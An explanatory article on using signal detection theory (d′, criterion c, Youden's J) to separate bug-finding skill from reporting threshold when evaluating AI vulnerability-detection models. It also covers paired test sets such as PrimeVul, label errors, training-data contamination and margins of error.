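# Telling bug-finding skill from reporting threshold when evaluating AI models

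## What a count of reported bugs mixes together

Automated vulnerability finding uses software to search programs for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data or take over the machine. For decades the main tools were static analysers, which scan code for suspicious patterns, and fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it fails. Large language models can now also read code, reason about how it could fail and write up the flaws they find.

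Developers usually describe the results with a count. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an estimated 23,019 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Such counts depend heavily on how the raw findings are filtered. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company Echo ran three leading models on the same three open-source projects and got 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, unreachable issues, documented behaviour and false positives, 121 distinct potential issues remained.

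Only one of those 121 issues had been reported by all three models, and 100 had been reported by a single model. A model may leave an issue out because it found nothing wrong with the code, or because it found something suspicious that fell short of its threshold for reporting. A count of reported bugs doesn't separate these cases. If a new model reports half as many bugs as its predecessor, it may be worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code, equally good but more reluctant to report, or better but also more reluctant.

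Skill is how well a model distinguishes vulnerable code from safe code, regardless of how readily it reports bugs. The reporting threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the model reports a bug.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Measuring either one requires code that the evaluator already knows to be flawed or sound. For example, an evaluator could show the model two functions, which are named blocks of code within a program. One copies a visitor's name into a space with room for 64 characters without checking its length, so a longer name spills into neighbouring memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. The other checks the length before copying. For each function, the model either reports a flaw or does not, which gives four possible outcomes.

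| | Model reports a flaw | Model reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | Hit | Miss |
| Safe code | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of vulnerable items that the model flags, or hits divided by the sum of hits and misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe items that it flags, or false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct rejections. These two rates describe the whole table, since the miss rate is one minus the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate.

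Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly vulnerable, or hits divided by hits plus false alarms. It depends partly on the base rate, the share of all examined items that are vulnerable, because a model that examines mostly safe code has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

Machine-learning researchers call the hit rate recall. Doctors call it sensitivity, as Landy notes in *Signal Detection Theory*, while psychologists use "sensitivity" for what is called skill here. So "the new model is more sensitive" can mean that it catches more of the flaws or that it distinguishes better between flawed and sound code, and a model can easily do one without the other.

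Published figures on AI bug finding are most often precisions. In the Mythos Preview case, independent security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical and judged 1,587 of them (90.6%) valid. That figure helps a maintainer decide whether to read the reports. But calculating a hit rate would require the total number of severe vulnerabilities in those projects, which nobody knows, and calculating a false-alarm rate would require a count of the safe pieces of code that the model examined and might have flagged. So the 90.6% doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the model left unreported, or how the precision would have changed if the model had reported more readily.

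A hit rate without a false-alarm rate doesn't separate skill from reporting threshold either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a memory test in which a participant studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw this one" every time. The participant scores 100%, but someone with total amnesia could get the same score by saying yes to everything. The test can distinguish the two people only if it mixes new faces in with the old ones. Similarly, a program that reports every function it reads as vulnerable will catch every vulnerability in the test.

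### Evidence, two bell curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard method for separating skill from threshold. It models how a person or system answers a yes-or-no question from uncertain evidence. Landy gives the example of a walker on a foggy night who wonders whether somebody is coming down the street. The walker sees a vague outline, hears something like footsteps, and perhaps smells a trace of perfume. The theory represents all of this evidence as a single number, its strength, which tends to be larger when somebody is there than when the street is empty.

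The same applies to code. A missing length check or data that comes directly from a stranger on the internet strengthens the evidence that a function is vulnerable, while a check that rejects bad input weakens it. Each function therefore falls somewhere on a line from "looks harmless" to "looks dangerous".

Safe and vulnerable functions each spread out along the line. A safe function can look dangerous because the check that protects it is in another file, and a vulnerable one can look harmless because its flaw appears only when two unlikely conditions coincide. The safe functions therefore form a hump towards the low end of the line, which overlaps with a hump of vulnerable functions towards the high end. The basic form of the theory assumes that both humps are normal distributions, or bell curves, with the same standard deviation, the usual measure of a curve's width.

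The threshold is a fixed point on the line, and the model reports exactly those functions whose evidence lies above it. The hit rate is the share of the vulnerable curve above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the safe curve above it.

Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), a standard guide to the arithmetic, works through a case in which the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart. If the safe curve is centred at 0 and the vulnerable curve at 2, a threshold of 0.5 gives a hit rate of 93.3% and a false-alarm rate of 30.9%. With the same curves, raising the threshold to 1.5 lowers the false-alarm rate to 6.7%, but it also lowers the hit rate to 69.1%. Moving the threshold always raises both rates or lowers both. Getting more hits and fewer false alarms at the same time requires less overlap between the curves,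 and a measure of skill reflects how small that overlap is.

The theory can be applied without finding such a number inside a language model. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applied it to three small language models answering trivia questions and calls the mapping "functional, not literal". The theory is used to separate the components of a score, not to describe how the model works inside. The bell curves are a stronger assumption, since real evidence may have a different distribution, and a single pair of rates is not enough to check this.

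### The formulas for skill and threshold

Two formulas turn a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F into a measure of skill, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", and a measure of the threshold, written c for "criterion":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, which has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For any share p, z(p) is the point on the horizontal axis that has the share p of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. The same change in a share moves z more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 60% raises z by 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% raises it by 1.10.

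The formulas for d′ and c follow from the picture if the safe curve is centred at 0, the vulnerable curve at d′, and the threshold is at t. The share of the safe curve above t is F, so t = −z(F). The vulnerable curve has the same shape but is shifted d′ to the right, so t = d′ − z(H). Setting these two expressions equal gives d′ = z(H) − z(F). The value of c is the threshold's signed distance from the midpoint between the curves, which is at d′/2, so c = t − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

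A d′ of 0 means that the model cannot tell vulnerable code from safe code, and larger values mean that the curves overlap less. A c of 0 puts the threshold halfway between the curves. c is positive when the model is reluctant to report and negative when it reports readily. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, where the threshold is 0.5, d′ is 2 and c is −0.5.

Values of c from different publications are directly comparable only if they follow the same convention. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors drop the minus sign, so a positive c indicates an eager reporter. Landy keeps the sign but measures from the centre of the safe curve instead of the midpoint, which puts a balanced threshold at d′/2 rather than 0.

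### Three models on one test

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator gives three models the same 200 functions, 100 vulnerable and 100 safe. Model A flags 80 of the vulnerable functions and 40 of the safe ones. Model B flags 50 and 14, and Model C flags 60 and 10.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 100 vulnerable) | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| False alarms (of 100 safe) | 40 | 14 | 10 |
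| Total reports | 120 | 64 | 70 |
| Precision | 67% | 78% | 86% |
| Correct answers (of 200) | 70% | 68% | 75% |
| Skill, d′ | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.53 |
| Threshold, c | −0.29 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

For Model A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25. Their difference gives a d′ of 1.09, and half their sum with the sign reversed gives a c of −0.29. The other two columns work the same way.

The last two rows show that A and B have practically the same skill, and that B reports far fewer bugs because its reporting threshold is higher. C's threshold is about as high as B's, but C separates vulnerable from safe code better than either of the others. You can't see C's greater skill in the raw count, which puts B and C close together and far behind A.

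The two-curve model predicts how many hits each AI model would get at a different threshold. If Model A became strict enough to raise only 14 false alarms, it would keep about 51 hits, within one of Model B's result. At 10 false alarms, A would keep about 43 hits, compared with Model C's 60. If C loosened its threshold until it raised 40 false alarms, as A does, it would catch about 90 of the 100 vulnerable functions, compared with A's 80.

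Precision rises from 67% for Model A to 78% for Model B entirely because B has a stricter reporting threshold. An evaluator who saw only these two figures might well conclude, wrongly, that B had learned to tell real flaws from harmless code.

The share of correct answers also depends on the reporting threshold. It is similar for A and B in this example, but the gap can be wide. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people on a memory test for faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones, and so gets 84% of answers correct. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also accepts half of the new ones, and gets 74% correct. Both have a d′ of about 2.0, so the ten-point gap comes from the second person's greater readiness to say yes.

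### Where the method comes from

The idea that evidence varies at random is older than signal detection theory. In 1860 the German scientist Gustav Fechner proposed that the same weight feels slightly heavier or lighter each time a person lifts it, and that people who misjudge two similar weights are accurately reporting a noisy sensation. For a long time afterwards, experimenters looking for the faintest sound a person could hear mostly counted how often listeners said they heard one. EBSCO's *Signal detection theory* explains that these counts also depended on how much a listener minded missing a sound, or looking foolish by reporting one that wasn't there.

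The remedy, signal detection theory, came from engineering. Radar operators in the Second World War had to pick out aircraft from random flickers on a screen. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* (Anderson, 2015) places the first work on the theory among radar researchers in the early 1950s. Wesley Peterson and colleagues published a mathematical treatment in 1954, and the psychologists Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the approach to human vision the same year. David Green and Swets then brought the field's work together in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), which is still the classic text.

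In 1949 L. H. Garland told the Radiological Society of North America that different radiologists sometimes read the same X-ray differently. This disturbed the profession until researchers established that radiologists disagreed partly because they wanted different amounts of evidence before calling an image abnormal. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, radiologists were consequently told to go through all the images once with a lenient threshold, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a strict threshold.

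Factory inspection is a closer parallel to a model that flags fewer bugs. Inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because they become more reluctant to reject an item, not because fatigue makes them worse at seeing faults. The cause determined which remedies worked, because measures that correct a drifting threshold would not improve an inspector's ability to see faults.

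### What an instruction can and cannot change

Anyone running a bug-finding model has the same choice of two remedies, and shifting the threshold is very easy. Landy notes that experimenters can shift a person's threshold simply by asking. A language model can be asked in its prompt, the written instructions that accompany a task. "Report only flaws you are certain of" raises the threshold and "report anything suspicious" lowers it, which is why Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that a model that has become better at finding bugs can still show lower recall when its prompt tells it to "be conservative".

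Some teams have good reason to want a strict threshold. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations, and has to deal with reports generated by other people's AI tools. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that assessing each report takes hours to days. At that rate, Model A's 40 false alarms could take a small team weeks to assess. A security team guarding a payment system might gladly accept them, since one missed flaw could do far more harm than the lost time.

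An instruction about how certain to be before reporting a bug moves Model A's threshold but leaves the curves where they were, so it cannot turn Model A into Model C. Separating the curves requires better evidence, which can come from a more capable model, more time to reason, tools for running the code, or new facts about the program. A prompt can supply such facts, for example that every caller of a function checks the length beforehand, and may then raise skill as well as move the threshold.

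Some settings that seem to change only the reporting threshold also change measured skill. Cacioli tested this with temperature, which controls the randomness of a language model's word choices. Over 168,000 trivia trials, temperature changed both the threshold and measured skill. The three models were small, two of them dated from 2024, and trivia is very different from code, but the result is a good reason to measure what a setting does before treating it as a threshold control.

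Confusing threshold with skill can make a model look better or worse than it is. A company that replaces Model A with Model B to get better precision is paying for an improvement it could probably have gotten by adding one sentence to A's prompt. An evaluator who treats B's 50 hits as the most it can find underestimates it, because B would find about 80, with 40 false alarms, if it reported as readily as A does.

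## Building a test set that includes safe code

Measuring skill requires both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, so a test set needs safe code. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested four models without any safe code. They took known vulnerabilities from a public dataset and asked the models whether each function was vulnerable. The right answer was always yes, so false alarms were impossible. Precision was therefore 100% by construction, and accuracy, the share of correct answers, was equal to the hit rate.

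Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 440 of the 451 functions (97.6%) that it saw without surrounding code. If Haiku also flags 10% of safe functions, its d′ is 3.25, and if it flags 90% of them, its d′ is 0.69. The test can't distinguish these cases because it gives no false-alarm rate, as Lira and colleagues acknowledge. One of them also graded a sample of the explanations, and 243 of Haiku's 251 correctly identified the flaw's type, location and cause. So Haiku was doing more than flagging every function, but a model can describe real flaws correctly and still report flaws in safe code.

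The lack of safe code also makes comparisons between setups hard to interpret. When Lira and colleagues added the code of the functions that the target function calls, GPT-4.1 Mini's hit rate fell from 73.8% to 54.0% on the 237 functions tested both ways. They conclude that the extra code made detection worse, but it may only have raised the model's threshold for reporting a bug, in which case its false alarms would have fallen too.

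### Easy and hard safe code

The choice of safe items strongly affects measured skill. Most functions in a program do harmless things, such as formatting dates. A model can often separate these from vulnerable functions by topic, because code that copies memory or reads network data is more often dangerous. It is much harder to tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version, since both do the same job and may differ by a single length check.

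Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, tested older models against both kinds of safe code. One of the models was StarCoder2, a 2024 model they trained further for the task. The rates and d′ values below are calculated from their published scores.

| StarCoder2 tested against | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,216 safe functions, mostly code that the repairs left alone | 12% | 0.6% | 1.3 |
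| 564 repaired versions of the vulnerable functions | 10% | 9% | 0.06 |

The hit rate hardly changes, but the model looks moderately skilled in one row and almost unable to tell the two kinds of code apart in the other. A d′ therefore means little unless the evaluator says what the safe items were, and two models are comparable only on the same items. Ordinary safe functions are better for estimating how many false alarms a model will raise when it scans a whole project, while repaired versions are better for testing whether it recognises the flaw itself. *Data and Context Matter* describes its dataset, VulGate, whose builders deliberately added safe functions that closely resemble vulnerable ones.

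Length can also reveal which version of a function has been repaired, because a repair usually adds a check. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found that the repaired version was longer in 87.5% of their pairs, so anyone shown both versions could usually pick the vulnerable one by its length. Evaluators should show the model one version at a time and check whether the result holds for pairs of nearly equal length.

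### PrimeVul's paired test

The most widely used set of such pairs is PrimeVul, which Ding and colleagues built from open-source C and C++ projects. They started from commits (recorded changes to a program's code) that fixed known vulnerabilities. The function before the fix is the vulnerable item, and the function after it is the safe item. They kept only pairs whose versions share at least 80% of their text.

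The original test set had 564 pairs, but later papers mostly use 435. The current release, DLVulDet's *PrimeVul* (2024), keeps only vulnerabilities for which the maintainers could retrieve details such as the project's address. Some studies lose a few more pairs in preparation. *ObliVul* (2026) uses 422, and *SBVUL* (2026) could retrieve the surrounding project for 414. TensorFlow, the Linux kernel and Vim account for 43% of these 414 pairs, so *SBVUL* samples at most ten pairs from any one project.

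The model judges the two versions separately, and each pair has one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| P-C (both right) | Flagged | Passed |
| P-V (both flagged) | Flagged | Flagged |
| P-B (both passed) | Passed | Passed |
| P-R (reversed) | Passed | Flagged |

Papers usually lead with P-C, but P-C depends on the threshold as well as on skill. Suppose a model flags every function with the same probability p. It gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p), which is 25% if p is 50% but only 9% if p is 90%. Cichoń and Dmitruk point out that a coin toss, at 25%, would beat 65 of the 68 models they tested. But the coin also reverses 25% of the pairs. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones gives a score of zero, whatever the value of p.

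### Getting skill and readiness from the four outcomes

That subtraction gives a standard measure of skill. If the four outcomes are shares of all pairs, they add up to 1. The model flags the vulnerable version in the P-C and P-V pairs, and the repaired version in the P-V and P-R pairs. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are therefore:

H = P-C + P-V

F = P-V + P-R

Subtracting the second line from the first removes P-V:

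H − F = P-C − P-R

Adding the two lines gives H + F = P-C + P-R + 2 × P-V. Because the four shares add up to 1, P-C + P-R equals 1 − P-V − P-B, and so:

H + F − 1 = P-V − P-B

The difference H − F is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a model that flags vulnerable and safe code equally often. The quantity H + F − 1 measures how readily the model reports vulnerabilities. It is positive when the model flags more than half of all the functions in the pairs and negative when it flags fewer than half. Its sign is the opposite of the threshold c's, and it is zero exactly when c is zero.

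Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 pairs right, flags both versions in 40, passes both in 20 and reverses 10. Its hit rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 50%. J is 0.20, calculated as either 0.70 − 0.50 or 0.30 − 0.10. Readiness is also 0.20, calculated as either 0.70 + 0.50 − 1 or 0.40 − 0.20.

J is easy to calculate, but it depends more on the threshold than d′ does. Model A in the earlier example had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, which gave it a J of 0.40. If its d′ stayed the same but its threshold rose until it flagged only 1% of safe functions, it would catch about 11% of the vulnerable ones, and J would fall to about 0.10. J therefore compares skill fairly only between models with similar reporting thresholds.

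### What recent papers show

Sun and Meng (2026) publish all four outcomes and J in *DREA*. In the DREA system, one model plans the investigation of a function while a cheaper model searches the rest of the project for evidence. They tested it on 100 pairs of Python functions and ran DeepSeek-V3.2 in four setups. The readiness column and two of the J values below are calculated from their published rates.

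| Setup for DeepSeek-V3.2 | P-C | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | J | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 19% | 39% | 32% | 0.07 | −0.29 |
| Whole file | 26% | 57% | 41% | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| One agent with search tools | 24% | 73% | 64% | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DREA | 42% | 80% | 45% | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Giving a single agent search tools nearly doubled the hit rate, from 39% to 73%. This would have looked like a large improvement on a test with only vulnerable code. But the false-alarm rate also doubled and J barely changed, so the tools mostly made the model more likely to report bugs. DREA raised the hit rate further with far fewer false alarms. With 100 pairs, each J has a margin of error of about ±0.12, which could explain the gap between 0.07 and 0.09 but not the gap between 0.07 and 0.35.

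*AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports P-C − P-R as a count of pairs, under the name VP-S. Its system, also called AEGIS, traces data through a project and then generates arguments for and against each suspected flaw. It got 122 of PrimeVul's 435 pairs right, which the paper presents as the best result so far. ReVD, a smaller model trained for the task, got 78 right. But AEGIS reversed 63 pairs and ReVD only 10, so ReVD has the higher VP-S, 68 against 59.

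ReVD flags far more code than AEGIS, with a readiness of 0.32 against −0.13, calculated from the published rates. Fang and colleagues argue that this inflates ReVD's score because a model that flags so much rarely reverses a pair. But heavy flagging also makes correct pairs rarer, and a model that flags at random has an expected VP-S of zero however much it flags. The J values, 0.16 for ReVD and 0.14 for AEGIS, are too close to show which system is more skilled. AEGIS may still be more useful to a team with little time to check reports, because its false-alarm rate is lower, at 37% against 58%.

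F1, the most common score in this field, does not separate skill from readiness to flag code. It is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. On a set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, a program that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.667. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave seven models the same 1,000 pairs, and GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, 0.672. It flagged both versions in 82% of pairs, and its J was only 0.09.

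P-C can mislead too. In the same test, the small model Qwen3-8B got 20.7% of pairs right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 17.7%, but Qwen3-8B reversed 11.2% of pairs and Opus only 1.9%. Opus therefore has the higher J, 0.16 against 0.10. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend publishing P-C − P-R and a margin of error along with all four outcomes. For 37 of their 68 models, J was too close to zero to rule out flagging at random. The test gave the models single functions with no surrounding code, so these scores are weak evidence of what newer models can do with a whole project.

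### Wrong labels

All of these calculations depend on correct labels, and the labels in older datasets are often wrong. Dataset builders usually label a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it. But developers often change other functions in the same commit, for example to report errors differently. Ding and colleagues compiled manual checks of seven earlier datasets and found that between 24% and 94% of the "vulnerable" labels were correct.

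Wrong labels limit even a perfect detector's score. If 10% of the functions labelled vulnerable are really safe, and 10% of those labelled safe are really vulnerable, a perfect detector will appear to have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its measured d′ is z(0.90) − z(0.10) = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, although its true d′ is infinite.

The effect on J follows a simple rule. If a share a of the "vulnerable" labels and a share b of the "safe" labels are wrong, and the model treats the mislabelled functions like others of their true kind, then:

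measured J = (1 − a − b) × true J

If 10% of the labels on each side are wrong, every model's J falls by a fifth. Model A's rates of 80% and 40% would become 76% and 44%, and its d′ would fall from 1.09 to 0.86. Its readiness would stay at 0.20, because equal error rates leave H + F unchanged. An evaluator could easily mistake the effect of these errors for a lack of skill.

Ding and colleagues' remedy was to label a function as vulnerable only if it was the only one the fix changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability pointed to it. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the second were correct. An evaluator should also check a sample of any new set by hand, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, checked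 50 pairs and found 98% of the labels correct, but the true error rate could still be about 10%. Reproducing the flaw in a running program gives stronger evidence, and Cichoń and Dmitruk's collection includes 1,541 pairs for which somebody had done this.

Sun and Meng note that a "safe" label on a repaired function means only that the documented flaw is gone. If a model finds a different, real flaw there, the finding counts as a false alarm. This matters more as models get better at finding undocumented flaws, so experts should read a sample of the apparent false alarms and remove any function that turns out to be vulnerable.

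### Functions that cannot be judged alone

Some labels are correct but can't be determined from the function alone. Li and colleagues describe a function that assembles a message from pieces. It stored the message's length in a variable that could not hold numbers above 65,535, so a very long message made the program reserve too little memory and write past the end of it. The repair used a larger variable. The repaired function still requests memory through a helper function, erealloc, without checking that the request succeeded. GPT-4o, which saw only the repaired function, reported the missing check as a vulnerability. That would have been reasonable for an ordinary memory request, but erealloc, which is defined elsewhere in the project, stops the program if the request fails, so the function is safe.

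To remedy this, Li and colleagues supplied relevant code from elsewhere, such as the functions that the target calls. Most of their 13 models answered 50–55% of questions correctly without this code, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% with it. On a balanced set J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so J rose from at most 0.10 to 0.34. We can't attribute the whole rise to the extra code, because the prompts also marked the lines that might be at fault, and they changed the scoring rules at the same time.

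Another approach is to let the model fetch the code it needs. Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, found that agents able to look up other functions distinguished vulnerable from safe code better than models without such access. For the vulnerable version, Sun and Meng supplied the whole project as it stood before the fix, and for the repaired version, the whole project as it stood after. An evaluator who does this should withhold the project's change history, since it would reveal the repair.

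If supplying the whole project is impractical, the evaluator can leave out the functions that need it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) keeps only pairs with types of flaw that can be detected from the function alone, such as a division by zero, and only functions of up to 150 lines. Missing context then affects the score less, but the score applies only to self-contained flaws.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

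A model can flag a vulnerable function because of something harmless in it, and a yes-or-no test counts this as a hit. Sun and Meng call such cases "Lucky Hits". They had another model, GPT-4.1, compare each explanation with the documented flaw. Two security researchers checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 96% and 94% of them. Between 26% and 55% of the hits were lucky, depending on the model and setup. DeepSeek-V3.2 with DREA flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions but explained only 36 of them correctly.

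If an evaluator counts a hit only when the explanation is right, the same rule has to apply to the safe code. If the rule lowered DeepSeek's hit rate to 36% but left its false-alarm rate at 45%, J would be −0.09, wrongly suggesting that the model flags repaired code more often than vulnerable code. Li and colleagues avoid this by asking about the documented flaw in both versions. They count a flag on the vulnerable version as a hit only if the explanation identifies that flaw, and a flag on the repaired version as a false alarm only if the explanation claims that the flaw is still there.

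This rule has a loophole, because a model may focus on another suspected problem in the repaired code and never check for the documented one. In their stricter mode, Li and colleagues tell the model to set the other problem aside and look again, for up to four rounds. They do this only for repaired functions, which gives the model extra chances to raise a false alarm but not to score a hit. Giving both versions the same number of rounds would be fairer. *SBVUL* makes explanations easier to check by recording which statements in each function are vulnerable.

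### Code that the model saw in training

A model may also recognise a function from its training data. Ding and colleagues found that in one older dataset 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of functions in the training portion. For PrimeVul they removed duplicates and put the most recent commits in the test set. This keeps the test functions out of PrimeVul's own training portion, but a general language model may have read them elsewhere, along with the fixes and the public vulnerability reports. Cichoń and Dmitruk say they cannot rule this out, because most of the pairs they used were public before any of their models came out.

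The effect on the scores depends on what the model remembers. If it remembers the fix, it may get both versions right, which raises J. If it remembers only that the function once had a vulnerability, it may flag both versions, which raises readiness. On a test with only vulnerable code, both kinds of memory raise the hit rate, and the evaluator can't tell either from real detection.

The most reliable remedy is to use vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training data ends. Ullah, Han and colleagues did this in 2023 in *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?*, using 15 vulnerabilities from that year, each in its vulnerable and repaired forms, to test models whose training data ended in 2022 or earlier. Such a set will usually be small and has to be rebuilt for each new generation of models.

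Evaluators can also disguise older code. Ullah and colleagues found that renaming functions and variables or adding library functions could make GPT-4 answer wrongly in 17% of cases and Google's PaLM2 in 26%. If evaluators disguise both versions of each pair in the same way, they can compare J before and after. A large drop would suggest that the model had been relying on familiar names or remembered code.

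## Calculating skill and threshold from one set of results

An evaluator with a sound test set and a model's answers can calculate skill and threshold in a few minutes. The steps are to count the four outcomes, adjust any rate of exactly 0% or 100%, convert the two rates into d′ (skill) and c (threshold), and estimate how much chance could have affected the result.

### From counts to d′ and c

The evaluator should publish the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, because percentages alone don't show the margin of error. Some answers fit none of these four outcomes, because a model may decline to answer or reply in a form that the scoring program can't read. Quan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerabilities in Python Packages and Their Detection*, got 23 unusable answers out of 300 from one older model, CodeQwen1.5. Counting such answers as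 "nothing reported" makes a model look more reluctant to report bugs, while dropping them shrinks the test and may remove the functions that the model found hardest. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator applies it to every model and publishes the number of unusable answers.

Rates of exactly 0% or 100% need an adjustment, because z is infinite for both. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a hit, half a false alarm and one item of each kind:

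H = (hits + 0.5) / (vulnerable items + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (safe items + 1)

Suppose a model catches 60 of 100 vulnerable functions and raises no false alarms on 100 safe ones. The corrected false-alarm rate is 0.5/101, or about 0.5%, and d′ is 2.83. With no false alarms on only 20 safe functions, d′ would be 2.23, and with none on 1,000 it would be 3.54. Because the number of safe functions largely determines the result, the evaluator should state next to d′ that the model raised no false alarms and how many safe functions were tested.

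The main alternative to the log-linear rule changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/N and 1 with (N − 0.5)/N, where N is the number of items of that kind. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values of d′* (Hautus, 1995) compared the two rules in simulations where the true d′ was known. The log-linear rule was usually closer to the true value and always underestimated it, while the alternative could err in either direction. Neither rule makes the estimate reliable when the threshold is very lopsided. When the true d′ was 1 and the simulated observer accepted 95% of the safe items, the alternative rule gave an average estimate of only 0.56 with 100 trials.

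Suero, Privado and Botella (2017) prefer the alternative in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices of the signal detection theory*, partly because it leaves ordinary rates unchanged and partly because a critic had found some of Hautus's simulated thresholds unrealistically lenient. The choice hardly matters for ordinary rates. It is more important that the evaluator picks a rule before seeing the results and uses it for every model. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used the log-linear rule in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* to calculate d′ and c for 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They studied refusals instead of bugs, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe request as a false alarm, but the arithmetic is the same.

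Stanislaw and Todorov give the Excel formula for d′ as NORMSINV(H) − NORMSINV(F) and for c as −(NORMSINV(H) + NORMSINV(F))/2. A model that flags 60 of 100 vulnerable functions and 20 of 100 safe ones has an H of 0.60 and an F of 0.20. NORMSINV(0.60) is 0.25 and NORMSINV(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 1.09 and c is 0.29. The log-linear correction would lower d′ only to 1.08.

These rates mirror those of Model A in the earlier example, which flagged 80 vulnerable and 40 safe functions. The two models have the same d′, and their thresholds, 0.29 and −0.29, are equally far from the midpoint on opposite sides.

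### The margin of error

A different sample of 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions would have given somewhat different rates. The standard error measures how much d′ would typically vary between such samples. Its square, the variance, has one part for each rate:

variance of d′ = H(1 − H) / [Nᵥ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [Nₛ φ(z(F))²]

Nᵥ and Nₛ are the numbers of vulnerable and safe items, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. H(1 − H)/Nᵥ is the sampling variance of H, and dividing it by the square of the curve's height converts it into units of z. The curve is low in its tails, so a small error in a rate near 0% or 100% becomes a large error in z.

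For the model with rates of 60% and 20%, the heights are 0.386 and 0.280. The first part is 0.24/(100 × 0.149) = 0.0161 and the second is 0.16/(100 × 0.078) = 0.0204. They add up to 0.0365, and the square root of that gives a standard error of 0.19. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±0.37, so d′ could plausibly be from 0.72 to 1.47. The standard error of c is half that of d′, so the 95% range for c is about 0.11 to 0.48. This test therefore shows that the model has some skill and tends not to report bugs, but it gives only a rough estimate of how skilled the model is.

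Suero and colleagues checked this formula, which dates from 1967, against 100,000 simulated experiments in each of 72 conditions, with 20 to 80 trials of each kind. In some conditions it greatly overestimated the error. An exact method, published by Miller in 1996, did at least as well in every condition. It calculates z for every number of hits the model could have scored, then calculates the variance of those values, weighting each by its probability. The exact method is the better choice for small tests or very high hit rates.

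The formula also assumes the model's answers on different functions are independent, which is often wrong. In a paired test, the two versions of a function are nearly the same, so a model that flags one tends to flag the other. A pair that raises the hit rate therefore usually raises the false-alarm rate too, and the two errors partly cancel in d′, which makes the margin smaller. If the model above flagged both versions in 18 of 100 pairs, its margin would shrink from ±0.37 to ±0.31.

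Including several functions from the same project makes the margin larger, because they share authors, style and helper functions. Ten functions from the Linux kernel carry less information than ten from ten different projects. An evaluator can allow for both effects by resampling whole projects. A program draws projects at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many projects as the original set, and keeps every pair together. It calculates d′ for the new set, repeats the process at least 1,000 times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can tell AI-written text from human text, calculated its margins this way, resampling groups of texts from the same source instead of projects.

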